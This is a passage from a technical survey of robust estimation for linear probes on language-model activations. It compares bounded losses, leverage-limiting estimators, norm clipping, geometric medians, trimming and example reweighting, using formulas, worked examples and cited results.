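$$\rho'(t)=e^{-\sqrt{\max(t,c)}},$$

where c is a tuning constant. Their estimate exists whenever the ordinary logistic estimate does. That guarantee doesn't cover separable data, where ordinary logistic weights grow without limit, so a probe with more dimensions than examples still needs a penalty.

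The density power divergence leads to a similar loss with a different tuning constant, written here as a:

$$p^{1+a}+(1-p)^{1+a}-\left(1+\tfrac1a\right)p^a,\qquad \nu=p^a(1-p)+p(1-p)^a .$$

Basu and colleagues used it for the logistic regression tests described earlier. As a approaches 0, it becomes ordinary logistic regression. At a = 1, it amounts to minimizing (1 − p)², the squared gap between the predicted probability and the label, which is the loss Chi and Scott use. *Robust adaptive Lasso in high-dimensional logistic regression* (Basu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to data with more features than examples, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.

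The next table gives the factor that multiplies the activation, scaled so that every loss has a factor of 0.5 at the decision boundary.

| Margin | Logistic | Croux–Haesbroeck, c = 0.5 | Density power, a = 0.5 | Density power, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 1 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.026 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
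| 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |

These losses limit the effect of a large-norm example far on the wrong side of the decision boundary, because the factor multiplying its norm in the gradient falls faster than the norm grows. They don't limit the effect of a large-norm example along the boundary, where the size of the gradient is still half the example's norm. This explains why the Bianco–Yohai estimator has unbounded influence, a result Bianco and colleagues attribute to Croux and Haesbroeck.

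Chi and Scott argue that examples with extreme inputs contribute very little, because extreme inputs tend to produce predicted probabilities near 0 or 1. That tendency fails when the extreme part of the input is unrelated to the label, as with a massive activation that has nothing to do with the concept.

### The price of non-convex fitting

A bounded loss can't be convex unless it is constant, and Yu and colleagues show that minimizing one is NP-hard in general. In practice, researchers run a local search and use the solution it finds. Zhao and colleagues prove a robustness guarantee for bounded losses, but it covers only the global minimum, and they leave the behavior of local minima open.

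In the hundred-point example, if the last positive point is at (−100, 0) and the loss is (1 − p)², the global minimum is at a large positive first weight, as it should be. There, the 99 ordinary points have almost no loss, the outlier has the maximum loss of 1, and the average loss is about 0.01.

But starting from zero weights, gradient descent on any loss that depends only on the margin initially moves the weights in the direction of the mean difference, which the outlier has reversed. With small steps, it therefore stops at a first weight of about −0.0002, where the average loss is near 0.25. It reaches the right solution only if it starts from a first weight above about 0.015.

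To deal with local minima, Loh first fits a convex robust loss, then starts the non-convex fit from that solution. Loh proves that this reaches a good solution for regression with well-behaved inputs. With the outlier at (−100, 0), however, Huber's loss gives a first weight of −0.0001, which again has the wrong sign. An ordinary logistic fit to clipped activations would be a better starting point.

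Zhao and colleagues simulated 50 training examples per class in ten dimensions and moved one example further and further to the wrong side. At the largest distance, logistic regression did little better than guessing, while the bounded sigmoid loss, 1 − p, kept the error close to the lowest achievable.

Bianco and colleagues warn that a ridge penalty can dominate the fit when the loss is bounded, because the penalty keeps growing with the weights while the loss cannot exceed a constant. They prefer bounded penalties, including one that depends only on the direction of the weight vector, although that one favors directions with few nonzero coordinates. They also choose the penalty strength using the robust loss on held-out data, because with the usual loss a few outliers there can determine the choice.

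### Estimators that also bound leverage

Generalized M-estimators put a limit on the input as well. Loh writes them in a common form, in which the pull of an example is

$$w(x)\,\ell'\big(r\,v(x)\big)\,x .$$

The function w reduces the weight of long inputs, and v rescales the residual before the loss caps it. The general version multiplies x by a matrix that puts the coordinates on comparable scales before taking the norm. The table uses the plain norm and Huber's loss with k = 1. In the Mallows and Hill–Ryan estimators, inputs with norm up to b = 1 keep full weight. The last three columns give the length of the pull for an example of norm 20 at three residual sizes.

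| Estimator | w(x) | v(x) | Residual 0.04 | Residual 1 | Residual 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 400 |
| Huber | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 20 | 20 |
| Mallows | min(1, b/‖x‖) | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Schweppe | 1/‖x‖ | ‖x‖ | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Hill–Ryan | min(1, b/‖x‖) | same as w | 0.002 | 0.05 | 1 |

The Mallows estimator downweights large-norm examples regardless of how well the probe fits them, so an informative example of norm 20 loses 95% of its weight, just as a harmful one does. A stricter version uses the weight b²/‖x‖², which removes 99.75%.

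Schweppe's estimator does not reduce the pull of a long example if its residual is small enough. With Huber's loss, this means computing each example's ordinary least-squares pull and shortening it to length k if it is longer. The informative example keeps its full pull of 0.8 only because the fit is very close. The longer an example is, the smaller its residual must be to avoid the cap. According to Loh, Schweppe designed the estimator to be optimal for a measure of the stability of its variance, subject to a limit on influence.

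Of these methods, Hill–Ryan gives the least weight to large-norm examples that fit moderately well. It is equivalent to shrinking the activation and its target by the same factor, so a label of +1 on an activation with 20 times the usual norm becomes a label of 0.05 on an activation with the usual norm. Norm clipping shrinks the activation but keeps the label at +1.

For logistic regression, Croux and Haesbroeck multiplied each example's loss by a Mallows weight. Boente and Valdora (2023), in *Robust estimation for functional logistic regression models*, note that the R package RobStatTM implements the method without weights as logregBY and with them as logregWBY. The weighted version gives zero weight to any example whose inputs lie too far from a robust center.

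A weight on the input makes a definite bound possible. *Privacy-preserving parametric inference* (2019) combines a Huber-capped residual with a Mallows weight in logistic regression, and bounds the largest influence of any example by

$$\frac{2\,c\,K}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where c is the cap on the residual, K is the largest possible value of w(x)‖x‖, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that plays the role of the Hessian. With more dimensions than examples, that eigenvalue is zero when the matrix comes from the sample, and the bound is useless. A ridge penalty makes it positive, so the two work best together.

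Mozafari-Majd and Koivunen (2023), in *The Adaptive τ-Lasso*, object to such weights in high dimensions because one bad coordinate can reduce an example's weight to zero, which also discards what its thousands of good coordinates contribute. How much this matters for a probe depends on the token. The first token of a text contains no information about the rest, so nothing useful is lost by discarding it, but a full stop in the middle of a text may have massive activations in a few coordinates and useful information in the others.

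### Clipping, normalization, medians and trimming

The remaining methods change or select the activations themselves. All except trimming by loss use distances, so the first step in most is to choose a center c, which can be the origin.

Norm clipping replaces each activation x with

$$\tilde x=c+(x-c)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x-c\rVert}\right).$$

Setting the threshold τ to a multiple of the median distance is safer than setting it to a high percentile. If 6% of the inputs have very large norms, the 95th percentile is also very large and clipping does little, but the median stays ordinary until nearly half the inputs are affected.

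Clipping gives convex losses some of the protection against outliers that they lack on unbounded inputs. Zhao and colleagues proved that when a kernel (a function that measures the similarity of two inputs) is bounded, the number of outliers needed to turn a classifier by 90 degrees grows with the size of the training set, even for an unbounded loss. A linear probe on clipped activations meets this condition. If the probe has a ridge penalty λ, no offset and a clipping threshold τ, its logistic loss on any example is at most about τ√(log 2/λ) when that quantity is large, so the guarantee weakens as τ rises or λ falls.

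Unit normalization replaces x with (x − c)/‖x − c‖ and has no threshold to tune. It is equivalent, up to a common scale, to clipping with τ below the smallest distance from c in the data. It also lengthens short vectors, which is a drawback because an activation close to the center may differ from it mostly by noise, and normalization gives that noise the same weight as a clear signal.

The geometric median replaces the average of a class. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the examples:

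$$\hat m=\arg\min_z\sum_i\lVert x_i-z\rVert .$$

The geometric median minimizes the sum of unsquared distances to the examples, so each example contributes a vector of length 1 to the gradient, however far away it is. The difference between the two class medians can therefore replace the mean-difference direction. Minsker and Strawn (2023) note in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* that the median is unique unless all points lie on one line.

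The usual method for computing it, Weiszfeld's algorithm, starts from the mean and repeatedly takes a weighted average:

$$z\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i x_i/\lVert x_i-z\rVert}{\sum_i 1/\lVert x_i-z\rVert}.$$

An implementation has to avoid dividing by zero when z lands on an example. The only tuning choice is when to stop. Minsker and Strawn derive how small the gradient must be to guarantee a given accuracy. This threshold is stricter when nearly all the variance lies along one direction, which can happen when one coordinate dominates the activations.

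The median differs from the mean when the data are skewed, even without outliers. A compromise called median of means splits the N examples at random into k blocks, averages each block and takes the geometric median of the averages. One block gives the mean, and N blocks of one example each give the plain median. Minsker and Strawn show that for broad classes of heavy-tailed distributions the error is at most a constant times

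$$\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\lVert\Sigma\rVert\,k}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − exp(−√k), where Σ is the covariance matrix, tr Σ its total variance and ‖Σ‖ its largest variance along any direction. More blocks make a large error less likely but loosen the bound. Protection against bad examples also requires most blocks to be free of them. If 1% of examples have very large norms and each block has 100 examples, about 63% of the blocks contain at least one, and the method offers little protection. The Lee–Valiant estimator, another robust estimator of a mean, also begins with a rough center and then limits the effect of distant examples.

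Trimming by norm takes one pass. The researcher computes each example's distance from the center, drops either every example beyond a threshold or a fixed share of the most distant ones, and fits the probe to the rest. Because trimming does not use the labels, it also removes good leverage points.

Trimming by loss keeps the h examples that the probe fits best. Least trimmed squares minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, and trimmed likelihood does the same with the logistic loss. A common algorithm fits the probe to a random subset, computes the loss of every example, refits to the h examples with the smallest losses, and repeats the last two steps until the selection stops changing. The sum of the h smallest losses never rises, but the search can end in a poor local minimum, so it has to be repeated from several starting subsets. Yu and colleagues note that finding the best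 subset is NP-hard.

They also show that trimming and bounded losses belong to the same family. Both give each example a weight between 0 and 1 and fit the weights together with the model. A bounded loss penalizes lowering a weight, while trimming fixes the sum of the weights at h.

Trimming by loss can work very well against wrong labels. In an example from *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026), logistic regression reached a test accuracy of 99.1% when trained on clean data and 89.3% after an adversary flipped 1% of the training labels. A trimmed fit that kept 95% of the corrupted training set reached 98.4% and gave every flipped example a weight of zero. The paper did not test extreme inputs, so this result is little evidence of how well trimming handles examples with very large norms.

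### Breakdown point and efficiency

*Robust Statistics for GNSS Positioning under Harsh Conditions* defines the breakdown point as the smallest share of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its proper value. In *The Breakdown Point*, Davies and Gather trace the idea to Hampel's 1968 and 1971 work on estimating the center of a distribution. The mean has a breakdown point of zero in large samples because one example can move it any distance. The breakdown point is at most 50% for estimators that are affine equivariant, meaning they transform with the data under any linear change of coordinates.

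Efficiency measures how much precision a robust estimator loses on clean data. It is the variance of the standard estimator divided by the variance of the robust one. At 95% efficiency, a researcher using the robust estimator needs about 5% more data to match the standard estimator's precision. The table lists standard values for large samples with Gaussian noise.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency |
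|---|---|---|
| Mean, least squares | 0 | 100% |
| Median in one dimension | 50% | 64% |
| Geometric median in 2 dimensions | 50% | 79% |
| Geometric median in 100 dimensions | 50% | 99.5% |
| Huber regression, k = 1.345 standard deviations | 0 if inputs can be extreme | 95% |
| Least trimmed squares, 5% left out | 5% | 72% |
| Least trimmed squares, 25% left out | 25% | 28% |
| Least trimmed squares, 50% left out | 50% | 7% |
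| MM regression | 50% | 95% |

MM regression starts from a fit with a high breakdown point and refines it with a bounded loss. The efficiency figures for the geometric median assume equal variance in every direction. If a few directions have most of the variance, the efficiency along them is closer to the low-dimensional values.

Least trimmed squares loses 28% of its efficiency when it leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of clean data, because the largest residuals carry much of the information about where the fit should be. Trimming by norm loses less efficiency for Gaussian data in many dimensions. All norms are then nearly equal, so dropping the 5% of examples with the largest norms is almost like dropping 5% at random, and a class mean loses about 5% of its efficiency.

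Binary labels don't have Gaussian noise, so these values are only a rough guide for classification. *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (2026) simulates logistic regression with 100 examples and five inputs, and reports an efficiency of 93% for the Bianco–Yohai estimator, tuned for the comparison, and 87% for its weighted version. Bounding leverage therefore lowered efficiency more than using the robust loss alone, although the tuning constants also affect this gap. Chi and Scott compare the trade-off for their own loss to choosing a median over a mean.

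Clipping does not guarantee that a probe's direction will withstand bad examples whenever they make up less than 50% of the data. If a fraction ε of one class is bad and every activation lies within τ of the center, the bad examples can move that class's mean by up to 2ετ. They can reverse the mean difference once this shift exceeds the distance between the class means. If the means are a tenth of τ apart, just over 5% of one class is enough.

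A practical way to choose a tuning constant is to try many values. *Robust Regression with Density Power Divergence* describes a procedure that starts at a 50% breakdown point and gradually moves toward the standard fit while tracking the residuals. On contaminated data, the outliers' large residuals suddenly shrink at the value where the fit begins to follow the outliers. The last value before that drop gives the most efficient fit that still resists them.

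### The remedies applied to a hundred points

In the hundred-point example, any reasonable threshold separates the long example from the other 99. The next table shows the error of the mean-difference direction for three positions of the long example, with distances measured from the origin.

| Remedy | Long example at (1, 100) | At (50, 50) | At (−100, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45° | 18.5° | 180° |
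| Norm clipping at 2 | 1.2° | 0.8° | 0° |
| Unit normalization | 0.6° | 0.4° | 0° |
| Trimming the longest example | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Geometric median of each class | 0° | 0° | 0° |

Clipping to norm 2 moves the example at (1, 100) to approximately (0.02, 2). The positive mean is then (0.98, 0.04) instead of (1, 2), and the difference between the class means is (1.98, 0.04). Normalization halves the remaining error because it shortens the long example to norm 1 instead of 2.

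The geometric median of the positives is exactly (1, 0), because the 49 ordinary positives all lie there and the last one exerts only a unit-length pull, which can't move the median away. Weiszfeld's algorithm approaches this point quickly. One step from the mean, (1, 2), reduces the second coordinate to 0.04.

The zeros depend on the ordinary examples having no spread. Real data would leave some sampling error, so the size of the improvement is more informative. Of the 100 copies of the LLaMA2-7B start token discussed earlier, 60 are positive and 40 are negative. Clipping them to the ordinary norm of 47 would cut their contribution to the mean difference from about 19 to 0.9, and trimming them would remove it.

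### When dimensions exceed examples

Classical robust statistics usually measures how far an example lies from the rest with the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the variance in each direction. This fails completely when dimensions outnumber examples. With n examples in general position and at least n − 1 dimensions, the squared distance from the sample mean, computed with the pseudoinverse of the sample covariance, is

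$$\frac{(n-1)^2}{n}$$

for every example. With 1,400 passages and 4,096 coordinates, all 1,400 squared distances equal about 1,398. An activation 1,000 times as long as the others would look no different.

The robust version has the same problem. The weights in logregWBY come from the minimum covariance determinant method, which searches for the subset of h examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. If there are at least h dimensions, that determinant is zero for every subset, so the method cannot distinguish between them.

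Problems begin well before that point. *Extending TCLUST to higher dimensions* (2026) notes that a related method, which trims outliers while clustering, becomes less satisfactory from about 8 or 10 dimensions. *Fast Robust Regression via Orthogonal Block Updates* (2026) tested regression on 300 gene measurements from 882 patients, after giving 15% of the patients artificial extreme inputs. Standard MM regression failed to trim a noticeable share of these patients and took several minutes. The paper's own method trimmed more of them and took about 35 seconds, but the test still had nearly three examples per dimension.

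Trimming by loss fails on separable data because a lightly penalized probe fits every example, including outliers and mislabeled ones, so no losses are large. The order of the small losses is also misleading, because large-norm examples on the correct side of the boundary tend to have the smallest losses. Trimming therefore drops small-norm examples near the boundary and keeps the large-norm ones.

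Simulations of logistic regression in *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data* (2026) are consistent with this. With 100 examples and 100 or 200 features, two versions of a trimmed estimator with a mixed ridge and sparsity penalty were unstable and often had larger errors than standard sparse logistic regression, which has no protection against outliers. A stronger ridge penalty keeps the losses away from zero and might make trimming more useful, but it also moves the probe toward the mean difference, which is more sensitive to examples with large norms.

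Computing a Euclidean norm doesn't require a covariance matrix, so clipping, unit normalization and trimming by norm still work in any number of dimensions. Their results depend on where the data are centered. In the hundred-point example, the long example pulls the mean of all the data up to (0, 1), and centering there before unit normalization raises the error from 0.6 to 1.4 degrees.

The effect is much larger when many examples have very large norms. In a training set of 2,000, the 100 LLaMA2-7B start tokens shift the mean by about 47, roughly the norm of an ordinary activation. After centering on that mean, every ordinary example has a large component pointing away from the start tokens, so unit normalization shrinks the rest of its activation. The geometric median of all the activations is a safer center because 5% of the examples can move it only a little.

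## Reweighting examples: theory and tests on final linear layers

A researcher can limit the pull of long examples by multiplying their logistic loss by the Mallows weight:

$$q_i=\min\left(1,\frac{b}{\lVert x_i\rVert}\right).$$

Clipping at b around the origin multiplies the activation by the same qᵢ used to reweight the example. Even so, under a weak ridge penalty, either clipping or reweighting can improve a probe's direction while the other makes it worse.

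### Norm-based weights compared with clipping

For an example with margin m before clipping, the pulls on the weight vector are

$$\text{weighted: } q\,\sigma(-m)\,y\,x,\qquad \text{clipped: } q\,\sigma(-qm)\,y\,x .$$

At zero weights every margin is zero, so the weighted and clipped pulls both equal qyx/2 and the first step of gradient descent is the same. After that the two fits differ, because clipping also shrinks the margin. For an example with norm 20b and a margin of 10, the weighted pull has a negligible length of 0.00005b. Clipping reduces the margin to 0.5, which gives a pull of length 0.38b. If the same example is misclassified with a margin of −10, the weighted pull is larger, at almost b compared with 0.62b for the clipped pull.

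The hundred-point example, which has a long positive at (1, 100), shows how this affects the probe's direction. With b = 2, reweighting gives the long example a weight of 0.02, while clipping moves it to about (0.02, 2). The table gives the angle between the logistic probe and the correct direction, which is the first axis.

| Ridge penalty | Unchanged | Weighted | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 100 | 42° | 1.2° | 1.2° |
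| λ = 1 | 7° | 0.9° | 1.3° |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.9° | 0.3° | 6.7° |
| Vanishing (maximum margin) | 0° | 0° | 26° |

Both remedies remove nearly all of the error when the penalty is strong, but clipping is worse than leaving the data alone when the penalty is weak. Along the first axis, the original long example has a margin of 1, like all the others, but the clipped example has a margin of only 0.02, so the maximum-margin classifier rotates to increase that margin. Unit normalization shortens the example further and rotates the classifier by 45 degrees.

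### Why fixed weights fade on separable data

Byrd and Lipton (2019) found that loss weights had little effect on neural networks trained long enough to separate their training data. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that for linear classifiers with an exponential or logistic loss, fixed positive weights leave the maximum-margin limit unchanged.

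A simple argument makes this plausible. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies don't change which classifier has the largest minimum margin. The shape of the loss explains fractional weights too. For large margins the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and

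$$q\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m+\log(1/q))}.$$

A weight of 0.05 therefore acts like adding 3 to the example's margin, which matters when margins are around 2. But without a penalty, margins grow indefinitely, and the added 3 becomes negligible.

Clipping instead multiplies the margin by 0.05, and the effect of that factor does not fade as the weight vector grows, so clipping and unit normalization change the endpoint of training. Zhai and colleagues describe the same distinction among losses that adjust a classifier's scores by class. Adding a constant to the scores affects only the path of training, while multiplying them changes the endpoint.

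The weights do affect speed. Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the probe's direction after t steps and the maximum-margin direction by a constant times

$$\frac{\log n+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\Vert\,q)+M}{\gamma\,\log t}.$$

Here γ is the largest achievable minimum margin, and all weights lie between 1/M and M. The middle term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between each example's share in the maximum-margin solution and its share of the total weight. Large weights on the examples nearest the boundary reduce this mismatch, which can speed up convergence. Downweighting a large-norm example can delay convergence if that example is among those nearest the boundary.

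Zhai and colleagues extended the result to weights that change during training, as in methods that repeatedly upweight high-loss examples. The limit is the same if the activations are linearly independent and each weight converges to a positive value. They also proved that, for squared loss with more dimensions than examples, gradient descent from a given starting point reaches the same exact fit whatever the weights. In a small test with six images of handwritten digits and 784 coordinates, an unweighted fit, a weighted fit and a fit with changing weights all converged to the same weight vector. The Hill–Ryan estimator has the same weakness when the probe fits every label exactly, because shrinking an activation and its target together doesn't change the condition for an exact fit.

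A weight of exactly zero is outside these theorems. It amounts to trimming, which can change the endpoint.

The optimizer matters more than the choice of positive example weights in this regime. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) studied Adam, a common optimizer that rescales each coordinate's step. When Adam uses the whole dataset at each step, it ends at a maximum-margin direction that limits the largest coordinate of the weight vector instead of its length. When it uses one example per step, on artificial data where all coordinates of an example have equal size, it behaves like gradient descent with example weights that keep changing. Those weights stay between two positive constants, so it still reaches the ordinary maximum-margin direction. These results omit the small constant that implementations add for numerical stability. According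 to earlier work they cite, Adam with that constant reaches the ordinary maximum-margin direction.

### Penalties, early stopping and overlapping classes

The theorems assume that training has no penalty term and never stops, and that a linear classifier can separate the data. If any of these conditions fails, the example weights can have a lasting effect.

If the classes overlap, some examples keep a substantial loss, and their weights continue to affect the fit. Xu and colleagues show that the weights then determine the fit within the subspace spanned by the examples that can't be separated. In the hundred-point example, placing the last positive example at (−100, 0) makes the data inseparable without an offset and reverses the unweighted logistic probe. Giving that example a weight of 0.02 restores the correct direction, and the probe's first weight is then 3.9.

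Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated Byrd and Lipton's experiments and found the same contrast. On two separable clouds of 512 points each, logistic regression converged to the maximum-margin boundary whether the class weights were 10:1, 1:1 or 1:10. On two interlocking crescents, which no straight line separates, the boundary still depended on the weights after 10,000 passes through the data.

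For a ridge-penalized probe with squared loss, the dependence on the weights is explicit. If Q is the diagonal matrix of the weights, the solution is

$$w=(X^\top QX+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Qy .$$

But reweighting has little effect when the penalty is weak. Zhai and colleagues used a linear approximation to prove that, in very wide networks, if the penalized model's training loss is below a small ε, its outputs differ from the unweighted model's by at most about √ε. In their test with six digits, a penalty of 0.1 gave the same solution for all weightings, while a penalty of 10 gave different solutions and kept the training loss above zero.

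How strong the penalty must be depends on the data. If the bad example is moved to (−100, 1), the hundred points are separable again, but only by directions almost perpendicular to the first axis. With λ = 0.01, the unweighted probe is 89.5 degrees off. Giving the bad example a weight of 0.02 reduces the error to 0.2 degrees, because correcting it would now reduce the loss by less than the penalty added by the very long weight vector required. With no penalty, both fits end 89.4 degrees off.

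Early stopping works in a similar way. With a step size of 1, the weighted probe in this example is about 0.3 degrees off after 100 steps and 45 degrees off after about 19,000. The weight delays fitting the bad example but doesn't prevent it.

On real data, training usually stops long before the final layer reaches the maximum-margin solution. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained the final layers of image and text classifiers without a penalty. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the layers' directions had not converged to that solution.

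Bao (2026), however, shows in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* that with an exponential loss, the direction partly aligns with the maximum-margin direction early on, and only the remaining alignment is very slow. The guaranteed early cosine similarity is typically about √γ, where γ is the margin after scaling all inputs so that the longest has length 1. One example 20 times as long as the rest can shrink γ by a factor of 20 and the guaranteed similarity by a factor of about 4.5. This early guarantee is therefore weak when the data contain high-norm examples.

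Other forms of regularization can't reliably replace a ridge penalty. Vo trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights from 1:128 to 128:1. The effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 passes through the data. A ridge penalty partly restored it, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. When one class was up to 16 times as large as the other, weighting did not correct the imbalance even with the penalty.

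### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading of weights to the exponential tail of the logistic loss, and propose a loss that falls more slowly:

$$\ell(m)=\frac{1}{(m-\beta+1)^{\alpha}}\quad\text{for } m\ge\beta .$$

Below β, the loss can have a logistic, exponential or linear shape, provided that the whole curve is smooth, convex and decreasing. On separable data, gradient descent then converges to the direction

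$$\hat w=\arg\min_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\ \sum_i\frac{q_i}{(y_i\,w\cdot x_i)^{\alpha}}\quad\text{subject to } y_i\,w\cdot x_i>0\text{ for all } i .$$

This direction depends on the weights but not on β, on the shape below β, or on the starting point. Examples with larger weights tend to get larger margins.

The formula also shows exactly how weighting and clipping differ. Clipping multiplies an example's margin by q, which multiplies its term by 1/q^α. For α = 1 and an example with norm 20b, clipping therefore multiplies the term by 20, while norm-based weighting divides it by 20. A researcher who clips activations and then trains a lightly penalized probe to separate them may be increasing the influence of the examples that clipping was meant to limit.

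The constraint in the formula limits the effect of any weight, since the probe must still classify every training example correctly. Changing the loss therefore can't fix the probe when the bad example is at (−100, 1), and fixing it requires a penalty, early stopping or trimming.

Wang and colleagues designed the loss for unequal classes. Their theory assumes far more dimensions than examples, with one class τ times as large as the other. For α = 1 and under suitable conditions, giving the smaller class a weight of about τ³ makes the test error approach zero as the problem grows. The usual correction for class size would be a weight of τ, but a larger weight is necessary because the ratio between the two classes' total gradients depends on the cube root of the weight. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8 once the imbalance is severe enough.

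Their experiments used whole neural networks, trained past perfect training accuracy. One dataset had ten cats for every dog, and the other had celebrity faces in four groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. Weighting improved test accuracy with the new loss but had little effect with cross-entropy, the standard logistic-type loss. The weighted new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9%, and raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 increased the gains.

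Early stopping helped both losses. The new loss still did better on cats and dogs by a statistically significant margin, but the gap was smaller on the faces. A carefully tuned loss that rescales the scores by class did about 2% better on cats and dogs, so polynomial tails are only one way to make the correction last.

### Upweighting, upsampling and subsetting a final layer

The final layer of a neural classifier is a linear classifier on its input activations, so retraining only this layer is very close to fitting a linear probe. Researchers usually do this because the original classifier relies on a misleading cue, such as the background of a photograph, and fails on groups where the cue leads to the wrong class. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and cue.

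*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) compares three ways of sampling the data for retraining. It uses held-out examples from two image datasets (Waterbirds and CelebA) and two text datasets (CivilComments and MultiNLI). The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Unbalanced | Classes balanced | Groups balanced |
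|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |

Balancing can greatly change a linear layer's behavior even when the activations stay the same. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair and blond men make up 0.9% of the training images, balancing more than doubles worst-group accuracy. Class balancing has no effect on MultiNLI because its classes are already equal in size.

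Hill and colleagues, in their December 2025 study, compared three methods of balancing on the same four datasets:

- Subsetting discards random examples from the larger classes until all classes match the smallest.
- Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples so that each class appears equally often on average.
- Upweighting keeps all the data and multiplies the smaller class's loss by the ratio of the class sizes.

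Upsampling and upweighting have the same objective on average, but their results can differ. When Hill and colleagues trained whole networks on CelebA and CivilComments, both methods led to sharp falls in worst-group accuracy during training. Retraining the final layer avoided most of this instability. Retraining with any of the three class-balancing methods gave about the same worst-group accuracy as the best class-balanced network, even if the original network had been trained with poor class balancing.

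The three methods sometimes performed differently. When Hill and colleagues balanced groups instead of classes on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was consistently higher after retraining with subsetting than with either of the other two methods.

After retraining, average accuracy was similar for all balancing methods and for different proportions of minority examples, so accuracy on the worst group improved with little loss in average accuracy. However, subsetting lowered average accuracy during the training of whole networks, which Hill and colleagues attribute to the loss of data.

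They also found that most of the benefit of retraining came from the balance of the data. When they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, retraining generally beat the original network only if the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. This revises the claim by LaBonte and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later study, that retraining on equally unbalanced data offers a "free lunch".

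Subsetting can discard most of a dataset. LaBonte and colleagues' group-balanced subset of CelebA has 92 images per group, or 368 of the about 9,900 available. The original version of the method averages ten fits on different subsets, which makes use of some of the discarded data.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the cost of discarding data for a linear layer with squared loss and fewer dimensions than examples. They assume two Gaussian classes with equal variance in every direction. Let δ be the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, and let π₊ and π₋ be the shares of the smaller and larger class. The weight on the smaller class that equalizes the two error rates is

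$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}.$$

With a 20% minority and five examples per dimension, this gives a weight of 7, while the usual ratio of class sizes gives 4. If each class mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint between the classes, a weight of 7 makes both error rates 5.5%. Subsetting to equal classes leaves two examples per dimension and gives error rates of 9.1%. When δ reaches 2π₊, no finite weight can equalize the errors.

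Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula by retraining the final layer of an image classifier on as few as 20 examples. Because most of the layer's coordinates were nearly irrelevant, they counted only the two or three dimensions that accounted for 99% of the variance. The formula did not predict the best weight exactly, but when data were scarce, its larger weights gave better worst-class accuracy than weights based on the ratio of class sizes.

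All of these experiments weight examples by class or group rather than by norm. They also measure accuracy, so they don't show whether reweighting makes a concept direction more stable. The mathematics of when positive weights matter still applies to norm-based weights, as does the finding that reweighting a linear layer can substantially change its decisions in ordinary, finite training. The size of the gains does not carry over, because balancing gives more influence to rare examples that the researcher wants to classify correctly, while norm-based weighting reduces the influence of examples that may be uninformative.

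Some weighting schemes from this literature could worsen the problem of high-norm inputs. Automatic feature reweighting, which Hill and colleagues analyze, gives an example more weight when the original network assigns its label a lower probability. This helps if low probabilities identify a neglected group, but a mislabeled start token would also get a low probability and therefore a large weight.

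### Effective sample size

Unequal weights usually reduce the amount of data behind an estimate. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i q_i\right)^2}{\sum_i q_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as precise as the weighted average, if all examples are independent and equally noisy. For n examples, it equals n when the weights are equal and is close to 1 when a single weight dominates.

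Suppose that 950 of 1,000 examples have norm b and the other 50 have norm 20b. Norm-based weighting gives each of the 50 large-norm examples a weight of 0.05 and each of the others a weight of 1. The weights add up to 952.5 and their squares to 950.1, so the effective sample size is about 955. Trimming the 50 large-norm examples would leave 950, so the two methods reduce the sample size by nearly the same amount.

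Assuming equal noise may overstate how much precision weighting loses. If an example's noise grows in proportion to its norm, the unweighted average of all 1,000 examples is only as precise as an average of 48 ordinary examples, while the weighted average is as precise as an average of 907.

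## Experiments that corrupt the training data on purpose

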